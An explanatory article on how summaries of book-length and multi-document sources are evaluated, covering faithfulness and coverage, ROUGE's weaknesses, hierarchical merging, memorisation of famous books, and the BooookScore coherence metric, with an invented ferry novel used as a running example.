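# Evaluating summaries and syntheses of book-length and multi-document sources

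## Why grading a summary requires knowing its source

A summary is a short text that stands in for a much longer source, which may be a single book, such as a novel, or a set of documents, such as a court file or a hundred research papers. A synthesis is a summary that combines information from several documents, including the points on which they disagree. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to a prompt, now produce both within minutes, and someone has to evaluate the results.

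Most people want a summary because they have not read the source. They can tell whether the summary reads well, but not whether it is accurate or what it leaves out. To judge those things, a grader must first spend many hours reading the source. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers and found that in 73 percent of them, no person graded the long summaries.

### Faithfulness, coherence and coverage

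In an invented novel of forty chapters, Marta and her brother Joss run a river ferry. In chapter 3, money disappears from the cash box, and Marta moves the box into her cabin and stops speaking to Joss. In chapter 12, she sells the ferry. In chapter 31, she finds and burns a ledger proving that their dead father took the money. The siblings make peace in the last chapter. A language model summarises the book in six statements: Marta and Joss run a ferry; money disappears; Marta suspects Joss; she sells the ferry; Joss confesses to the theft; the two make peace.

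A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it. This one is not, because Joss never confesses. Other cases are less clear, and researchers judge them differently. Krishna and colleagues use an older definition, under which a statement is an error if it contradicts the source or is not "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed" there. Marta's suspicion is acceptable under that definition, although the novel never mentions it outright. It could easily fail under a grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), which accepts only what the source directly supports or trivially entails and instructs the grader to reject doubtful cases. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) are looser and accept reasonable implications and broader or narrower wording. A faithfulness score of 90 percent may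 therefore not mean the same thing in different papers.

Whether a summary is faithful to its source is a separate question from whether it is true. A summary that adds a correct fact missing from the source is accurate but inconsistent, in the terms of *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021). A summary that repeats a mistake from its source is still faithful. The annotation guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) do not keep the two questions separate, since they let graders consult outside references for general knowledge that the source takes for granted. This hardly matters for a novel, but it may matter for a medical paper.

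Graders usually score faithfulness by breaking the summary into claims, each worded so that it can be checked alone, and dividing the number of supported claims by the total. The ferry summary has six claims, five of them supported, so it scores 0.83. Each claim has the same weight, so the invented confession lowers the score only as much as a wrong name for the boat would.

A summary is coherent if it makes sense to someone who reads only the summary. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) graded book summaries for coherence alone, because the books were so long that faithfulness was too hard to assess. Their method is source-free, meaning that the grader never looks at the source. It is also reference-free, meaning that it doesn't need a reference summary, which is usually written by a human and used as a standard of comparison. A reference-free method may still use the source.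 An unfaithful statement can even make a summary more coherent. In the ferry summary, the false statement about the confession explains why the siblings make peace, which a reader would otherwise wonder about.

Coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary contains, and any important content it leaves out is an omission. The ledger is a serious omission here. The guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* define key information as what a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential, so the grader has to know the source and rank its contents by importance. Omissions don't lower the faithfulness score. The one-line summary "Marta and Joss run a ferry" is faithful but nearly useless, and scoring schemes such as the one in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) therefore give faithfulness and coverage separate marks from 0 to 5.

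One shortcut for checking coverage, described in *LongSumEval* (2026), is to have a model answer questions about the source from the summary alone. A question that the summary doesn't answer points to an omission. Another shortcut is to compare the summary with a reference summary. *LOOMSUM* (2026) does this, and states that its measure captures the content of the reference and not everything in the source. If the reference omits the ledger, a model's score doesn't drop for omitting it too.

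### Why rejecting a claim takes more reading than confirming it

A grader can confirm that Marta sells the ferry by reading one page of chapter 12, but no single page can show that Joss never confesses, because novels don't list events that don't happen. Even after checking every quarrel about money and finding no confession, the grader can't rule out one elsewhere, such as in chapter 27.

The annotators in *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) ran into this problem. They were hired to check claims from machine-written summaries of recent novels they had already read. One summary said that a mother, Patricia, confronts a character called June over a manuscript, and the annotator rejected the claim simply because Patricia never confronts June. Another annotator, asked for quotations to support judgments about writing style and intent, remarked that "an accurate citation would be the whole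 book".

The asymmetry has exceptions on both sides. One passage is enough to refute a claim that it directly contradicts, as chapter 12 would if the summary had said that Marta gave the ferry away. Confirming a claim sometimes takes more than one passage. A later chapter may reveal that the sale fell through, and a claim such as "the siblings slowly grow apart" rests on dozens of scenes.

Omissions are even harder to detect than false claims, because a false claim gives the grader something to look up in the source. Nothing in the ferry summary hints at a ledger, so only someone who has read chapter 31, or has a list of important events from someone who did, will notice that it is missing.

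### Tokens, context windows and hierarchical merging

A program can do the reading instead, within limits. Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so a novel of 100,000 words is roughly 125,000 to 170,000 tokens. A model's context window is the amount of text, including input and output, that it can handle at one time.

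In 2023, GPT-4 as Chang and colleagues used it had a context window of 8,000 tokens, or perhaps twenty pages. Windows are now more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for each of the four current Claude models, and Google's *Long context* gives the same figure for Gemini. Nearly any single book fits, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has about half a million words and takes close to 600,000 tokens by the estimate of Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*. But a collection of documents can be longer than a book. The papers in one widely used scientific set average 5,906 words, according to Krishna and colleagues, so a hundred of them would come to between 740,000 and 985,000 tokens, which may or may not fit.

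For sources that do not fit, the standard workaround is hierarchical merging: the model summarises the text in pieces and then summarises the summaries. Chang and colleagues describe the procedure, which they adapted from work of 2021. With invented numbers it goes like this:

1. Split the source into chunks shorter than the window, each ending at the end of a sentence. A novel of 160,000 tokens makes 40 chunks of 4,000.
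2. Have the model summarise each chunk separately.
3. Put several neighbouring summaries into one prompt and have the model merge them. If eight fit at a time, 40 summaries become five. Where earlier merged summaries exist, the prompt can include them as context.
4. Repeat until one summary remains.

At every step, the prompt has to leave room in the window for the output. The weakness is in step 2, where the model works on chapter 31 without seeing chapter 3. It may mistake the burning of an old ledger for housekeeping and leave it out of the chunk summary, and later merges can't recover it. Chang and colleagues also tried incremental updating, in which the model reads the chunks in order and revises a single running summary. This gives the model the earlier plot but requires more complicated instructions.

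The technique is still in use now that context windows are larger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* (February 2026) describes a feature that automatically summarises older material before the window fills up. Details can presumably get lost there in the same way.

### Ways of giving a checker the source

A checker here is a person or system that labels claims as faithful or unfaithful. It is often a model judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A checker's results depend heavily on how much of the source it receives.

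A checker that has the summary but not the source can judge coherence. It can judge faithfulness by plausibility, and Joss's confession is entirely plausible. For a famous book, it may also rely on memorisation, which is what a model knows from its training data about a book or its published summaries. Kim and colleagues tested this setting on the recent novels in their study as a lower bound.

**Retrieved passages.** A search program picks out the parts of the source that most resemble the claim. Kim and colleagues used BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, and gave the judge the top five passages of up to 256 tokens each, about one percent of a 120,000-token novel. (They also tried quotations picked by human readers, which are relevant but often short.) For the confession, such a search would return the quarrels about money, and the judge could not tell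 whether the event is missing from the book or only from the passages.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, examined a related method. For each sentence *s* of the summary, a program finds the *K* most similar sentences in the source and adds a few neighbouring sentences to each, which gives *K* snippets *d*. An automatic scorer *M* then rates the sentence against each snippet, and only the best rating counts:

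score(*s*) = the maximum of *M*(*s*, *d*) over the *K* snippets

The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. Taking the maximum over source passages for each sentence makes sense if one good passage is enough to confirm it. But if Marta signs the sale in chapter 12 and the buyer backs out in chapter 13, chapter 13 has no effect on the score. Mujahid and colleagues tested six scorers by rewriting summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as by using synonyms or logically equivalent negations. The scores should not have changed, but those from all six scorers did to some degree. The scorers were also less reliable on claims that resemble many parts of the source, which are the claims one expects in a summary of a long book.

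An entailment model estimates whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Researchers train such models mostly on pairs of single sentences, and they work poorly on whole documents. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. When the model was given both texts whole, it estimated the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then scored each summary sentence against every document sentence and kept its highest score. The results were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which lowered the average to 0.67 and showed which sentence was unsupported.

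This method misses claims that follow only from several passages taken together. Marta's suspicion follows from the moved cash box and the silence together, but neither entails it alone. Each pair for her suspicion may well be labeled neutral, and so may each pair for the invented confession, so a true claim with scattered evidence can look the same as a false one.

**The full text.** The judge gets the entire source and one claim. In principle, this is the only setting in which it can reject the confession for the right reason. But a model does not necessarily use a text well just because it fits in the context window. The Decoder reports that performance drops as the input grows. On a test of finding hidden information in one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 only 18.5 percent. Google claims retrieval above 99 percent for Gemini, so scores probably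 depend a good deal on the test, and finding a planted item is a different task from establishing that an event is nowhere in the book. Cost is another drawback. At OpenAI's standard price of 10 US dollars per million input tokens, checking 20 claims one by one against a novel of 120,000 tokens costs 24 dollars, though reusing stored input lowers that considerably.

### Testing the checker

Since every one of these checkers can fail, researchers have to test it on claims whose correct labels they already have. Suppose that careful readers have labelled 100 claims, 10 of them unfaithful, and that a checker gives these results:

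| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Faithful claims | 6 | 84 | 90 |

Precision is the share of rejections that are right, here 6 of 12, or 50 percent. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker catches, here 6 of 10, or 60 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by rejecting everything.

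Plain accuracy would mislead here, because the checker labels 90 of 100 claims correctly, but so does a checker that accepts every claim. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unfaithful claims labelled correctly (60 percent) and the share of faithful claims labelled correctly (93 percent). The first checker scores 77 percent on this measure, and the checker that accepts everything scores 50. F1 depends on which label it is computed for. For the faithful label, the first checker scores 94 percent and the checker that accepts everything scores 95.

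Real data are often this lopsided. Kim and colleagues tested their judges on 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims, so they reported F1 separately for each label. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues assembled, the share of good summaries ranges from 7 to 91 percent. On the dataset with the lowest share, a checker that rejected every summary would be right 93 percent of the time. Laban and colleagues used balanced accuracy, and their best method scored 74.4 percent on that measure in 2021.

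Researchers also apply the two words to summaries themselves: faithfulness is then a kind of precision, and coverage a kind of recall.

Precision is easier to measure than recall. For the checker in the table, measuring precision only requires a reviewer to recheck the 12 claims it rejected. To measure recall, someone has to find the four bad claims among the 88 it accepted, and must know the source well enough to reject them. Chang and colleagues faced a similar problem with coherence errors and measured only precision, because recall would have required a complete list of the errors in each summary.

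The trusted labels also contain errors. Krishna and colleagues found that the average spread between annotators evaluating summaries of science fiction stories was 18.5 points on a 100-point scale when they rated whole summaries, but 6.8 when they judged single clauses. Judging smaller units makes labels more consistent, but annotators can agree and still be wrong. A checker that makes the same mistakes will then look more accurate than it is.

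## Well-known and popular books: reader ratings, word overlap and memorised plots

The most direct way to grade a book summary is to ask people who have read the book. OpenAI did this in 2021 for summaries written by a version of its language model GPT-3. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) describe the model and the ratings in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, but they were mainly interested in a wider problem called scalable oversight. Developers train models partly on human judgments of the models' output, and some work takes people too long to judge. Wu and colleagues give the example of summarising an entire field of research. Novels pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since the labellers hired to judge summaries took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the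 project as a test of methods for later models, whose mistakes will be harder to detect.

### Training on judgments of short passages

The method was a form of hierarchical merging that BooookScore later adapted. GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. Passage summaries had at most 128 tokens, and the model merged 10 to 13 of them at a time. Most books took three rounds of merging.

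During training, labellers worked on one step at a time. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they chose the better of two model-written summaries of the same input. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which summary a labeller would prefer, and then trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A labeller needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage of the book and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it.

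At the higher steps, the model merged summaries it had written earlier, and the labellers judged the merged summary against those alone. Suppose one passage summary of the ferry novel wrongly includes a confession by Joss to the theft. A merged summary that repeats the confession is then accurate under the labellers' instructions, and one that omits it may lose marks for coverage. Wu and colleagues recognised this weakness. They thought letting labellers consult the original text might have helped, but the model's short context window and the extra work for labellers were reasons against it.

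Some errors arose because passages were ambiguous out of context. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model, working from the passage alone, wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller with the same passage would have had little reason to object.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

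For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website where readers review books. These were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on which of the model's summaries were better.

Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15 percent received a 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any single step. Labellers' approval at each step was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the final summary, and the researchers could discover this only because some people had read the books.

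One low-rated summary covers *In an Instant*, a novel narrated by a girl called Finn who has died in a car crash. According to the human-written summary, her best friend Maureen survives and investigates the accident. In the model's version, the crash kills "Mo", who later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. Raters gave the model's summary 1.5 for accuracy, 3 for coherence and 2 overall. Labellers reported confusion between characters more often than any other problem. They also found serious omissions. For example, a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model did better on non-fiction. All six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings.

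These ratings come from people who knew the sources, and few later studies of book summaries have had raters who knew their sources equally well. But a score for a whole summary doesn't identify the false statements in it. The method is also slow. With two people reading each of 40 books, the reading alone took about 960 hours at the reported average.

### BookSum and its study guides

A cheaper approach is to compare the model's summary with an existing one. Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2021) assembled the *BookSum* collection for this purpose. It pairs plays, stories and novels from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of works whose copyright has expired, with summaries from online study guides such as CliffsNotes. The collection contains 217 titles and 405 book-summary pairs, because several guides may cover the same book. The average book has about 113,000 tokens and the average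 summary 1,167. There are also separate sets for chapters and paragraphs. Researchers still use the collection; *NexusSum* (2025), for example, tests a summarisation system on it.

The models that Kryściński and colleagues tested couldn't take a whole book as input. They summarised each paragraph separately, and a program joined the summaries to which the model assigned the highest confidence. Human judges rated the paragraph summaries from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality. They rated chapter and book summaries only for fluency and coherence, because judging the other two requires knowledge of the source, which was "prohibitively long". The book summaries scored between 3.79 and 3.91 for coherence, which is surprisingly high for text assembled from scattered paragraphs, but these scores don't measure whether the summaries were faithful.

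### How ROUGE scores a summary

The main automatic score for BookSum was ROUGE, a family of measures that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced. They count the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. Three versions are common:

- ROUGE-1 counts shared single words.
- ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.
- ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

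Researchers usually report F1 for each version, computing precision over the summary's units and recall over the reference's. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are often multiplied by 100.

Suppose that the reference for the ferry novel contains this sentence:

*Marta suspects Joss of taking the money from the cash box on the ferry.*

One model reverses the roles:

*Joss suspects Marta of taking the money from the cash box on the ferry.*

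Another model gets the story right in different words:

*Marta thinks her brother stole the cash that they kept aboard the boat.*

The reversed sentence contains the same 14 words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. It keeps 10 of the reference's 13 word pairs, losing only the three that involve a name, so its ROUGE-2 score is 10/13, or 0.77. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, not necessarily adjacent, has 12 words, so ROUGE-L is 12/14, or 0.86. The correct paraphrase has 13 words and shares four of them with the reference ("Marta", "cash" and "the" twice), so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 4 / (13 + 14), or 0.30.

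| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles reversed, false | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Paraphrase, faithful | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The reversal barely changes the score of a whole summary. A reference of BookSum's average length has more than a thousand word pairs, and losing three of them lowers ROUGE-2 by about 0.3 points out of 100. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) makes the same point about small factual changes in general. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar example about the Apollo 11 mission, in which the false answer scores higher than a correct paraphrase.

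Measurements on real summaries support this. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (2020) compared ROUGE scores with human annotations of three types of unfaithful errors. The correlations ranged from -0.19 to 0.14, where 0 means no linear relationship and -1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which scores fall as errors increase. Summaries with more invented content tended to score slightly higher.

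ROUGE scores also depend heavily on the wording of the reference summary. Kryściński and colleagues compared different study guides to the same book or chapter and found much the same content in very different words. A second professional summary could therefore score poorly against the first. They called ROUGE inadequate for evaluating models on this collection. BERTScore, a newer measure, compares words by meaning, which helps with synonyms. However, *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) concludes that it can't detect factual inconsistencies either.

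ROUGE scores on BookSum are difficult to interpret. The best model of Wu and colleagues reached 43.2 on ROUGE-1, against 39.5 for the strongest earlier model. Its final summaries were much shorter than the study guides used as references, so the researchers instead joined the summaries from one level below and scored those. A program that copied sentences from the book, choosing them by their overlap with the reference, scored 46.6. The 3.7-point gain over the earlier model may reflect better coverage, or it may reflect a length or vocabulary closer to the study guide's.

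### What models remember of famous books

Another weakness of BookSum is that its books, and many summaries of them, are free online, so both may be in a model's training data. This problem has worsened as models have grown.

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023; a different Chang from the one behind BooookScore) measured how much of 571 works of fiction OpenAI's models had memorised. The researchers took 100 short passages from each book, each containing a single name, and asked the models to fill in the name after removing it. In a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, someone and his family go to a farm after heavy rains to plant yams, and the model has to supply "Okonkwo", the hero's name. The passage offers almost no clue. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every name wrong, and always guessing "Mary", the most frequent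 name, would be right 0.6 percent of the time.

GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98 percent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 74 percent of those from *The Scarlet Letter* and 61 percent of those from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. It averaged 24 percent for novels published before 1923 and about 3 percent for bestsellers from 1924 to 2020. Among out-of-copyright books, the group from which BookSum takes its books, accuracy rose with the number of Google results for phrases from the book, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

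The test only measures memorisation of exact wording, and a model that fails it may still have learned the plot from reviews or encyclopedia articles. Wu and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-3. They gave it questions about books and films from the NarrativeQA dataset, without the source or any summary, and its answers matched or beat the best results they knew of on all but one measure.

Reference summaries have leaked into training data too. In their work on BooookScore, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first few words of BookSum reference summaries, and it completed several of them. A model that can do this can score well on ROUGE by reproducing the study-guide summary, without using the book in its prompt. Even if a model remembers only the plot, its score is weak evidence of how well it would summarise an unpublished manuscript or a court file. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule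 out that BookSum overlapped with their own training data, though after inspecting the intermediate summaries they believed the model had mostly worked from the books.

Disguising a famous book doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu and colleagues replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, and the model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort. Chang and colleagues used newly published books instead, but a model can still draw on related works it has memorised. A set of 40 books from 2020 included a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, and a labeller noticed that the model's summary included characters from the trilogy who don't appear in the prequel.

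### Summaries from the text and from memory

In 2026, Fu and colleagues examined models' memory of books directly by comparing summaries a model wrote with the book in its prompt to summaries it wrote without the book. They used 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*, and two models that could take in a whole book, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both.

Each model wrote five summaries of each book from memory, given only the title and author. It wrote another five from the full text, with instructions to ignore anything it already knew about the book. Pairing every memory summary with every full-text summary gave 25 comparisons. A model judge scored each pair as 1 if the memory summary was more complete, -1 if the full-text summary was, and 0 for a tie, so a book's total could range from -25 to 25. Each model judged its own summaries and the other's,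 and the researchers repeated the experiment at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied.

The full text usually won. The average over the 25 books was negative for every combination of writer, judge and temperature, and many single books scored below -20. But there were exceptions:

- *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between -3 and -25 when GPT-4.1 did.
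- *Ulysses* had positive scores in most cases, and they changed a great deal with the temperature.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest of the books, scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble using the text of a book that is very long, written in verse or unusual in structure. At least one exception has a simpler explanation. The researchers read some of the summaries themselves and found that Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were sometimes incomplete, although the model had not reached its output limit. Each summary is used in five comparisons, so an incomplete one can change the total by up to ten points. Because the 25 comparisons use only ten summaries, a score of 25 is weaker evidence than 25 independent wins.

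A more basic problem is that the judge's prompt contained the two summaries but not the book. The researchers asked which summary was more complete and had events or characters missing from the other, but not whether those events happen in the book. If one summary of the ferry novel said that Joss confesses, it could beat an otherwise identical summary without the confession because it contains an additional event. The classics were probably in the judges' training data, so the judges might have recognised some invented events, but the prompt gave them no reason to penalise these. The printed prompt also always puts the memory summary first, so a judge that tended to favour either position would have shifted all the scores in the same direction.

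The researchers generally agreed with the judges when they read the summaries themselves, but they describe this reading only for samples from the four books where summaries written from memory won. Models probably invent more when they work from memory, and if so, a judge that rewards extra events would favour those summaries. Summaries written from the full text won most of the comparisons anyway, so that result is probably sound. The four exceptions are more doubtful, because some of the extra content that won them may be false.

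## BooookScore: grading coherence without opening the book

Newly published books avoid most of the memorisation problem, but their summaries are harder to grade. A new novel has no study guide to serve as a reference summary for ROUGE, and few people have read it. Chang and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by grading the summary alone. Their score, BooookScore, is the share of a summary's sentences that don't confuse a reader who has only the summary.

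### SNaC and the trouble with overall ratings

Before co-writing BooookScore, Goyal worked with Li and Durrett on a predecessor, *SNaC* (2022). It studied book summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-3 summariser and film summaries from a smaller model. Many of the summaries read like lists of events. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Mr. Lorry appears without introduction, and the scene then jumps to a courtroom where Mr. Darnay, also not introduced, is on trial.

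The researchers first had three crowd workers rate the overall coherence of 100 summaries from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.19, compared with 0.48 for similar ratings of short news summaries. When workers instead read two to four sentences at a time and marked specific errors, alpha was 0.69 on whether a passage contained any coherence error. The easier yes-or-no question can't fully explain this improvement, because converting the news ratings to yes or no raised their alpha only from 0.48 to 0.49.

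Goyal and colleagues found about 30 coherence errors per summary. They declined to turn the counts into a score because they considered an error's severity subjective and dependent on the summary's purpose. BooookScore does produce a single score, by treating all errors as equally serious.

### Marking what confuses a reader

Chang and colleagues bought electronic copies of 100 books published within the previous year, with an average length of 190,000 tokens. They found reviews of these books online but no summaries, so a model was unlikely to have memorised one. GPT-4 then summarised each book twice, once by hierarchical merging and once by incremental updating, which works like this:

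1. The model summarises the first chunk of the book.
2. It receives the next chunk together with the summary so far, and rewrites the summary to include any important new information.
3. If the summary has grown past a length limit, a separate prompt tells the model to shorten it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the book ends.

The separate prompt is necessary because the models kept adding material and rarely removed any. In the invented ferry novel, a model working this way may still have the missing money in its summary when it reaches chapter 31, and can then explain why the ledger matters. It loses this advantage if an earlier shortening removed the money from the summary.

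Four freelance annotators with proofreading experience each reviewed the summaries of 25 books, without access to the books or any reference summaries. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, which took about half an hour per summary. They made 1,193 annotations, 840 on the incremental summaries and 353 on the hierarchical ones. The researchers sorted the annotations into eight types. Most of the examples below are about Proctor, the hero of Justin Cronin's *The Ferryman* (a real novel, unrelated to the invented one). The last column gives errors per 100 sentences for incremental updating and hierarchical merging.

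| Type | Problem | Example and the annotator's question | Inc. / hier. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place lacks key details | A "mysterious man" introduces Proctor to something called Arrivalism. Who is he? | 7.30 / 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | Watchmen capture Proctor on a mission to find Caeli. What happened to Caeli? | 4.25 / 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | Proctor asks Callista about the investigation. Why would she know anything about it? | 2.75 / 1.21 |
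| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | Thea adjusts to life in a new settlement. Why the shift to her? | 2.23 / 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | Proctor deals with problems at a school in two places. Why twice? | 2.12 / 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail adds nothing to the main plot | A father's flight leads to a chase on a pier. Why does this matter? | 1.42 / 1.03 |
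| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | Proctor marries his brother to Cynthia, his mother. How can a mother marry her son? | 0.97 / 1.03 |
| Language | Grammar or wording is faulty | Deborah is heartbroken "despite her love for him". Why "despite"? | 0.82 / 0.71 |

Causal omissions and salience errors were not among SNaC's error types. The three kinds of omission make up about two thirds of the errors in the incremental summaries and more than half in the hierarchical ones. Omission here means that a summary lacks information needed to understand something it mentions, not that it leaves out important content from the book. An annotator can ask what happened to Caeli because the summary mentions her, but would have had no reason to ask if the summary had left her out completely.

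The inconsistency in the table probably comes from a factual error about the family. Someone who had read the novel could say which relationship is wrong, but an annotator working from the summary alone can see only that the two conflict.

### How the score works

BooookScore replaces the annotators with GPT-4. The prompt defines the eight error types and includes two sample summaries with 42 annotated sentences, followed by the whole summary to be graded and one sentence from it. GPT-4 either answers "no confusion" or writes questions and names the error types. A confusion counts only if it would seriously hinder a reader in following the main story and nothing elsewhere in the summary clears it up, so the prompt includes the whole summary each time. The researchers also tried having GPT-4 annotate a whole summary at once, but it produced too many trivial questions.

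For a summary *S* with *n* sentences, and with *E* standing for the fixed part of the prompt, the score is:

BooookScore(*S*) = (number of sentences *s* in *S* for which GPT-4, given *E*, *S* and *s*, answers "no confusion") / *n*

A system's score is the average over all its summaries, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose a model summarises the ferry novel in 40 sentences. GPT-4 checks each sentence in a separate prompt and flags six. Sentence 9 mentions someone called Hanne, and GPT-4's output includes two questions, who she is and whether she is Joss's wife. Both are about the same gap, so the sentence counts once. Sentence 22 jumps from the sale of the ferry to a wedding, and four other sentences have similar faults. The remaining 34 are clear, so the score is 34/40, or 85. Each flagged sentence lowers the score by 2.5 points, whether the fault is a clumsy preposition or a missing motive.

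At 2023 prices, grading cost between 3 and 8 dollars per summary, compared with 15 dollars for an annotator.

### Precision without recall

To validate the method, Chang and colleagues had the same four annotators review flags on books they had not annotated. The annotators didn't know whether a person or GPT-4 had made each flag. They accepted 79.7 percent of the human flags and 78.2 percent of GPT-4's.

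These figures are slightly high because they include partial agreement, where the annotator found the passage confusing but objected to the question. One possible objection was that the summary answers the question elsewhere, in which case the sentence should not count as an error under the prompt's rules.

A bigger limitation is that the reviewers only saw flagged passages, so the acceptance rate measures precision, and recall is unknown. In the ferry example, suppose reviewers accept five of the six flags. If those five are the only confusing sentences in the summary, its true score is 35/40, or 87.5. If GPT-4 missed ten more, the true score is 25/40, or 62.5. In both cases, precision is five out of six and BooookScore reports 85.

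The human annotations can't fill this gap, because each summary had only one annotator, and the earlier SNaC data suggest that a single annotator misses many errors. Goyal and colleagues compared one annotator's marks with the combined marks of two others. The single annotator found 71 percent of the characters who appear without introduction, but only 36 percent of abrupt scene changes and 17 percent of references to events or objects that the summary never explained.

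Chang and colleagues also computed the scores from human annotations and got 82.1 for incremental updating and 89.4 for hierarchical merging, compared with 82.4 and 90.8 from GPT-4's flags. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4 and the annotators flagged similar numbers of sentences but may not have flagged the same ones. GPT-4 also reported more omissions and fewer duplications and language errors than the annotators did.

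Low recall matters less if the aim is only to rank systems. If a judge misses the same share of errors in every system's summaries, all the scores are too high but the order is right. Chang and colleagues cite *LONGEVAL*, which found that annotating only part of each summary can be enough for a ranking. But that argument doesn't cover a judge that reads the whole summary and misses one type of error more than others, because this favours the systems that make that type of error.

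Researchers still check model judges this way. *From Personas to Plot* (2026), which covers machine-written stories of up to 100 pages, uses a model as an editor. The researchers validated the editor's comments by sampling them and deciding whether they agreed. This check could not reveal problems that the editor had missed.

An alternative is to plant errors in a text so that they are known in advance. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) tested two model judges on texts with nine types of planted error, and both detected all nine at the highest severity. This is good evidence that such judges respond to incoherence. But the test used average ratings over many passages, so it doesn't measure what share of individual errors a judge would miss, and the texts were not book summaries.

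### What the score found in 2023

Chang and colleagues then used BooookScore to compare five models. All five are now out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The chunks were 2,048 tokens long, except in one pair of runs with Claude 2.

| Model | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2, chunks of 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |
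| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 72.4 | failed |

Small differences in score, such as the two points between Claude 2 and GPT-4 on hierarchical merging, could be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of 100 from GPT-4's incremental summaries, the average score varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Most gaps between the two prompting strategies are much larger. With small chunks, incremental updating produced less coherent summaries than hierarchical merging for every model that could do it. LLaMA 2 could not, and copied text from the book until it reached the length limit.

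Claude 2 improved by 12 points on incremental updating when its chunks grew to 88,000 tokens. An average-length book then has three chunks instead of 93, so there are far fewer updates and shortenings that could damage the summary. Models whose context window holds a whole book don't need to update, so the comparison now matters much less in practice for single books.

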